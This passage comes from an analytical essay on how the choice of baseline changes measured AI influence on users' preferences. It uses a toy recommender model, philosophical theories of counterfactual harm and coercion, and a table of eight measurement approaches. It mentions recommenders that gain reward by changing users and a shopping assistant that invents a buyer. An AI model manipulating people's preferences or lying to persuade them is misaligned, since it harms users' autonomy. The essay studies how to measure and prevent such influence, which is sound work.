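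Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ + 0.1(20 − Lₜ) + 0.1(sₜ − Lₜ)

Without an app, the last term drops out. The model is far cruder than the recommender simulation Carroll and colleagues published in 2022. They expected real users to be more complicated than their simulated ones, partly because people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. The model here illustrates how baselines work and doesn't predict what a real app would do.

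Suppose Ines could have one of four feeds. The first row of the table shows what would happen if she had none.

| Feed | Start | After 5 months | After 10 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 60 | 43.6 | 33.9 | 20 |
| Only cooking | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Matches her current liking | 60 | 43.6 | 33.9 | 20 |
| Balanced (half cooking) | 60 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 35 |
| Last year's (80 per cent cooking) | 60 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 50 |

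A random feed that averages 50% cooking has the same average effect as the balanced feed. The next table gives each feed's influence after ten months, defined as Ines's liking under that feed minus the baseline. Each column heading includes the baseline's value.

| Feed | Starting-preference (60) | No-AI (33.9) | Random-policy (37.7) | Default-policy, last year's feed (51.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
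| Only cooking | 0 | +26.1 | +22.3 | +8.9 |
| Matches her current liking | −26.1 | 0 | −3.7 | −17.1 |
| Balanced | −22.3 | +3.7 | 0 | −13.4 |
| Last year's | −8.9 | +17.1 | +13.4 | 0 |

The only-cooking feed has no influence by the starting-preference baseline, because Ines likes cooking exactly as much after ten months as she did in January. But it has the largest influence of the four feeds by the no-AI baseline, because she would have lost more than two fifths of that liking without it. The matching feed has no influence by the no-AI baseline, because it never pulls her away from her current preferences. The balanced feed has none by the random-policy baseline. Each of these three feeds has no influence by one of the three baselines and some influence by the other two.

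Some of these failures are small. The matching and balanced feeds leave Ines 3.7 points apart, so a rule that tolerated gaps of up to 5 points would pass both feeds under both the no-AI and random-policy baselines. Luck could easily produce a gap of that size. If the random feed draws a new percentage uniformly from 0 to 100 each month, the standard deviation of its users' liking after ten months is about 4.8 points. The gap from the starting-preference baseline is much larger, at more than 20 points for both feeds.

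The model doesn't specify how much anyone should like cooking, so somebody would have to supply a normative baseline. If the baseline is 70, because a good cookery teacher would have raised Ines's liking to that level, all four feeds fall short. The only-cooking feed comes closest, even though it had the most influence by the no-AI baseline.

Training the app to stay close to a baseline is meant to prevent influence, but it can lead to three very different feeds for Ines, depending on the baseline. If the app can choose any percentage of cooking and is penalised only for distance from her January liking, it will show her only cooking, because only that feed is strong enough to cancel out her friends' pull. With the no-AI baseline, it will match the percentage to her current liking, and with the random-policy baseline, it will show her a balanced feed. If her friends' liking were 10 instead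 of 20, even an only-cooking feed couldn't keep her at 60, but the app with the January baseline would still show her only cooking because that would keep her as close as possible.

The verdict also depends on when the comparison is made. At first, the balanced feed contains less cooking than Ines likes, so it speeds up her loss of interest. Once her liking has fallen below 50, the feed slows the loss instead. Compared with no feed, her liking is 1.4 points lower after two months, 0.4 lower after five and 0.3 higher after six. A researcher who measured only at six months would find almost no influence, although the gap is 3.7 points by the tenth month and eventually reaches 15.

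### Adding up the monthly steps

The stepwise baseline for each month is where Ines would have ended the month if the app had shown her nothing that month. With the only-cooking feed, she begins every month at 60. Her friends alone would take her to 56, but the feed keeps her at 60, so its influence is 4 points a month. Over ten months that adds up to 40 points, but the final gap from the no-AI baseline is only 26.1.

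The totals differ because her friends gradually wear away the effect of each push. If *G* is the gap between Ines's liking and what it would have been without the app, then

Gₜ₊₁ = 0.9Gₜ + 4

Only about 1.5 of the first month's 4 points are left by the end of the tenth month, while the last month's 4 points count in full. The 40 points measure how much the app pushed Ines, and the 26.1 points measure how different she is as a result. A regulator who wants to know how hard a company pushed its users might care about the 40 points, while Ines would probably care more about the 26.1.

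The total can also be too low. Suppose one video gets Ines to try baking, and the hobby then grows by itself. The total includes only the small step from the month she saw the video, but the gap keeps growing.

### When the baselines agree

The starting-preference, no-AI, random-policy and stepwise baselines all give the same answer if three conditions hold.

- *No outside drift.* Without the app, Ines's liking would stay where it was in January, so the starting-preference and no-AI baselines are the same.
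- *No lasting effect of mere exposure.* Seeing videos that nobody selected for her doesn't change her liking in the long run, so a random feed has the same effect as no feed.
- *No feedback from earlier influence.* A change that the app has caused neither fades nor grows, and doesn't alter how later events affect her. The monthly steps therefore add up to the final gap.

Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. If her friends' liking were also 60, Ines would stay at 60 without an app, so there would be no outside drift. But a balanced feed would still lower her liking to 55.5 after ten months, so the random-policy baseline would differ from the no-AI baseline. An only-cooking feed would raise it to 77.9, which is 17.9 points higher than without an app. The feed's monthly steps would add up to more than that, 28.9 points, because her friends would keep pulling her back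 towards 60.

Each condition fails in at least one study. People's choices between kidney patients drifted within days without AI advice. In the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, even a random recommender changed users' interests. On X, the ranked feed changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the researchers switched the algorithm off.

The baselines can't diverge as much over short periods. After one month, the only-cooking feed has an influence of 4 points measured against the no-AI baseline and 5 against the random-policy baseline, compared with 26.1 and 22.3 after ten months. This is one advantage of chatbot trials that last a few minutes.

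Even if all three conditions hold, the remaining baselines may give different verdicts. The default-policy baseline matches the others only if the reference system leaves people as they would have been without it. The normative baseline can differ even when nobody's preferences change, as with the gambler who would stay addicted without help.

### When a rival would have done the same

Suppose that if Ines didn't use this app, she would use a rival that also shows only cooking. Her liking after ten months would be 60 with either. If "no AI" means "without this app", the app counts as having no influence, even though she would be at 33.9 if she used neither. The same is true of the rival, so a regulator using this baseline to investigate the companies one at a time would clear both.

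The measured influence also depends on how similar the rival is. If the rival showed 80 per cent cooking, Ines would end up at 51.1 without the app, and the app's influence would be 8.9 points. The app's measured influence can therefore fall to zero if the rival copies it, even if neither the app nor Ines changes.

People whom researchers paid to leave Facebook partly replaced it, spending some of the time they saved on other social apps. A regulator setting rules for a whole industry could avoid the problem by asking what Ines would be like if no such app existed. That comparison gives the full 26.1 points, but the regulator couldn't use it to tell which company is responsible for them.

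### Pre-emption in theories of harm

Philosophers who study harm have the same problem, which they call pre-emption. One cause acts first and so prevents another from having the same effect. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway. On the most widely accepted account, an event harms someone only if he would have been better off without it. By that account, the heart attack did Batman no harm, which seems wrong.

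Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the usual account but give it a mathematical form and an explicit baseline, which they call the default action. If *y* is what happened and *ȳ* is what would have happened to the same person under the default action, the harm is

E[ max(0, U(ȳ) − U(y)) ]

where U is how good an outcome is for the person. The average is over what might have happened under the default, given everything known about the actual case. Cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default count as zero, so benefits to some people can't cancel out harm to others.

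Their medical example shows why this matters. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but the first harms nobody compared with no treatment, while 10 per cent of all patients die from the second when they would otherwise have lived. Average effects on preferences can hide the same kind of difference.

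The formula alone doesn't handle pre-emption. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals a man's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have done so. If the default is that the first thief leaves him alone, the man still loses his clubs, so the harm is zero. Their remedy is to leave out the causal path from the first thief's action to the second's. They calculate what would have happened if the first thief had not stolen the clubs and the second had still done nothing. The man then keeps his clubs, so the first thief harmed him. They call this the direct harm, and the harm along all paths the total harm.

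Farquhar and colleagues used the same technique but cut the path from the app to the user's preferences. For Ines, the path to cut leads from her use of the app to her use of the rival. She never used the rival, so the baseline is a world in which she uses neither, and the app's direct influence is 26.1 points.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts instead from a definition of causation that can handle pre-emption. One event causes another if changing the first would have changed the second while some other facts stayed as they actually were. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack but keep fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

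On their account, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for him than a default level of well-being
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

They add a third condition for "strict" harm, that the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse. Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring its driver. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If the default is that he is unhurt, the car harmed him but not strictly, which gives the manufacturer a possible justification. The driver believes he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes as well as on the default.

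An app can also replace something worse. Suppose the rival would have shown Ines only cooking, but the app she uses shows her 80 per cent cooking. Compared with the rival, the app lowers her liking for cooking by 8.9 points, but its direct influence raises it by 17.1. The company could say that it protected her from the rival, and a critic could say that it still increased her enthusiasm for cooking, only by less than the rival would have.

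Richens and colleagues doubt that one formula can settle such cases. They compare two stories with identical causal models. In one, a thief steals one of a man's two dollars before a better thief can take both. In the other, a woman shoots a captive she can't rescue, to spare him from being tortured to death. Only the thief seems to have harmed his victim, so Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. Carroll and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from the cases of Bob and Diana, whose numbers were also identical.

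### Which facts to hold fixed

The two groups criticise each other's remedies, and each has a point. Beckers and colleagues object that without an explanation of how to choose the paths, the modeller can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which holding facts fixed gives the wrong verdict. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But Beckers and colleagues' definition allows the modeller to hold fixed that this other sharpshooter never fired. The rescue would then succeed, so under this definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved him.

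The same difficulty arises if the app's videos give Ines a taste for politics that she would otherwise have acquired from the radio. The app pre-empts the radio, just as it pre-empted the rival that would have shown her cooking. If we hold fixed the fact that the radio didn't change her taste, the app is responsible for the whole change. But if we apply this remedy to every alternative cause, the baseline no longer allows for changes that ordinary life would have caused anyway, as it was meant to.

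One could hold the rival fixed but not the radio, arguing that companies should not be able to excuse themselves by pointing to each other, whereas people are bound to hear political news. This distinction is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about responsibility that the causal model doesn't contain. The choice also depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether Ines should delete the app needs the total influence, because she would still have the radio and the rival. Someone deciding whether the app's maker should compensate her would find the direct influence more useful.

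Another example from Richens and colleagues helps explain the earlier difference between 40 and 26.1 points. Someone steals money from a man, and a colleague replaces it. He ends up with as much as before, but the theft was still harmful. Similarly, Ines's friends undo part of the app's effect, but the app still had that effect.

These theories can help establish who caused a change in Ines's preferences, but they are less useful for deciding whether the change harmed her. Both require a measure of how good each outcome is for the person. Beckers and colleagues usually take this measure from the person herself, though they allow exceptions, such as using a parent's judgement instead of a child's. That leaves open whether to use Ines's judgement from January or from June.

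### The expected baseline and the required baseline

Both theories also leave the choice of default to whoever applies them. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who neglects to give a dying patient the standard treatment with a passer-by who also doesn't treat him. The patient dies in both cases. The doctor had a duty to treat him, so the natural default is treatment, and the doctor did harm by withholding it. The passer-by had no such duty, so the default is doing nothing, and she only failed to help.

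Beckers and colleagues give an example that depends more on custom. Someone thinks about tipping a waiter but keeps the money. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips and nearly always get them, so that getting one is the default, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. People can also disagree about the default in a single case. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family takes diagnosis by a human as the default. The hospital might reply that the system is more accurate overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred while using it.

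The philosopher Robert Nozick examined the choice between custom and duty in a 1969 essay on coercion. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he doesn't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he does. Telling them apart therefore requires a baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that each of these words can mean either what people can predict or what they have a right to expect. Kiener's article of the same title, in another encyclopedia, calls these the statistical and moral baselines.

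The normal and moral baselines usually lead to the same verdict. People normally walk home without anyone shooting them, and they have a right to, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either baseline. The verdicts differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if, and only if, the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not beat the slave at all, or own him.

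A much milder version can arise with Ines's app. Suppose the company promised its users a balanced feed but has always given them 80 per cent cooking, because a kitchenware firm pays for it. It now cuts the share to 65 per cent. After ten months, this would leave Ines at 44.4, which is 6.7 points below where the usual feed would have left her and 6.7 points above where the promised one would have. Both the company's claim that it has reduced its influence and Ines's complaint that it is still pushing cooking on her would be true.

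A default-policy baseline can be either expected or required. Last year's ranking algorithm and the previous model in Google DeepMind's safety tests are expected baselines. The trustworthy policy that Farquhar and colleagues recommend is closer to a required one. If the EU's manipulation ban is read as removing only the lie, its baseline is also closer to a required one, since it compares the AI assistant with one that behaves as it should.

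An expected baseline is easier to observe, but bad behaviour can become the norm. If every app on the market manipulated its users, none would look manipulative compared with the rest. A required baseline avoids this but invites a charge of circularity. Kiener reports that critics make this charge against moral accounts of coercion, since an act that counts as coercion only because it is wrong can't be wrong because it is coercion. Similarly, if "influence" means any departure from what a company ought to do, we have to establish that the company did wrong before we can find influence, so finding influence can't be a reason for concluding that it did wrong.

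When the two baselines diverge, Nozick himself used whichever one the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so he faces a threat. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only in such cases, and proposed that they always determine the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people would like free electricity, so Gorr's rule would turn an ordinary warning about an unpaid bill into a coercive threat.

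Nozick's rule is hard to apply to influence on preferences, because it uses Ines's preferences to choose the baseline and the app may have changed them. We would then need another baseline to decide which version of her preferences to use.

David Zimmerman suggested a different correction. Suppose an employer offers a destitute woman on an island just enough pay to survive. The job improves her situation. But if she is destitute only because the employer stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman would compare the job with the life she could have had if the employer had left her alone. The same reasoning applies to a company that bought and closed the other places where Ines could have watched videos. Her life without the app might now be dull, but the company made it dull and shouldn't benefit from using it as the baseline.

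Some philosophers avoid baselines altogether. Kiener describes Scott Anderson's view that coercion means using a large difference in power to limit or change what someone else can do. The equivalent for AI would be to judge the means of influence, such as lies or the exploitation of a compulsion, without calculating where the person would otherwise have ended up. This test is enough to condemn the shopping assistant's invented buyer, but it can't be used to estimate how much an honest feed has changed anyone, which most of the eight cases were designed to measure or control.

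### The eight cases compared

| Case | Baseline | Its job | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalties of Krakovna and colleagues | Starting state, inaction or stepwise inaction | To penalise an agent during training | Lost options compared with the start, with never acting, or with skipping the latest action | With the starting state, whether the agent caused the change; with stepwise inaction, delayed effects unless the designer adds rollouts |
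| Penalised recommender of Carroll and colleagues, 2022 | Starting preferences and preferences under a random feed | To penalise a recommender, in practice by rescoring its content | Choices that users would have valued less with either set of preferences | Changed views about things users never choose; whether users wanted the change |
| Path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues | Preferences under a trusted policy, under a rule for their usual development, or held fixed | To score a system so that it gains nothing by changing its users | Reward that depends on changing users, which it removes from the score | Changes that happen as side effects |
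| Changing reward functions of Carroll and colleagues, 2024 | Preferences if the system always did nothing | To define influence and, in some objectives, to score or limit policies | Any difference in the probabilities of preference sequences, including changes the system prevents | Whether the influence is welcome; switches between individuals that leave the probabilities the same |
| Experiments on social media feeds | A chronological feed, or leaving the platform while others stay | To measure the effect of an algorithm or a platform | What happens when an individual switches feeds or leaves | In removal trials, earlier effects that last; effects that reach people in both groups through friends and producers of content |
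| Google DeepMind's manipulation trial | Six slanted cards | To measure a chatbot's persuasive effect and inform a release decision | What the chatbot adds to the cards | Influence that the chatbot and the cards have in common |
| DeliberationBench | Changes in opinion during deliberative polls | To check whether language models influence people as good discussion does | Whether the proposals that gain support are the same ones | The size of each shift, the honesty of the arguments and the effect on a particular person |
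| Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act | The decision a person would "otherwise" have taken, which the Act does not define | To prohibit harmful manipulation | Decisions that a manipulative technique caused, if significant harm is at least reasonably likely | Slow changes in preferences that lead to a harmful decision much later |
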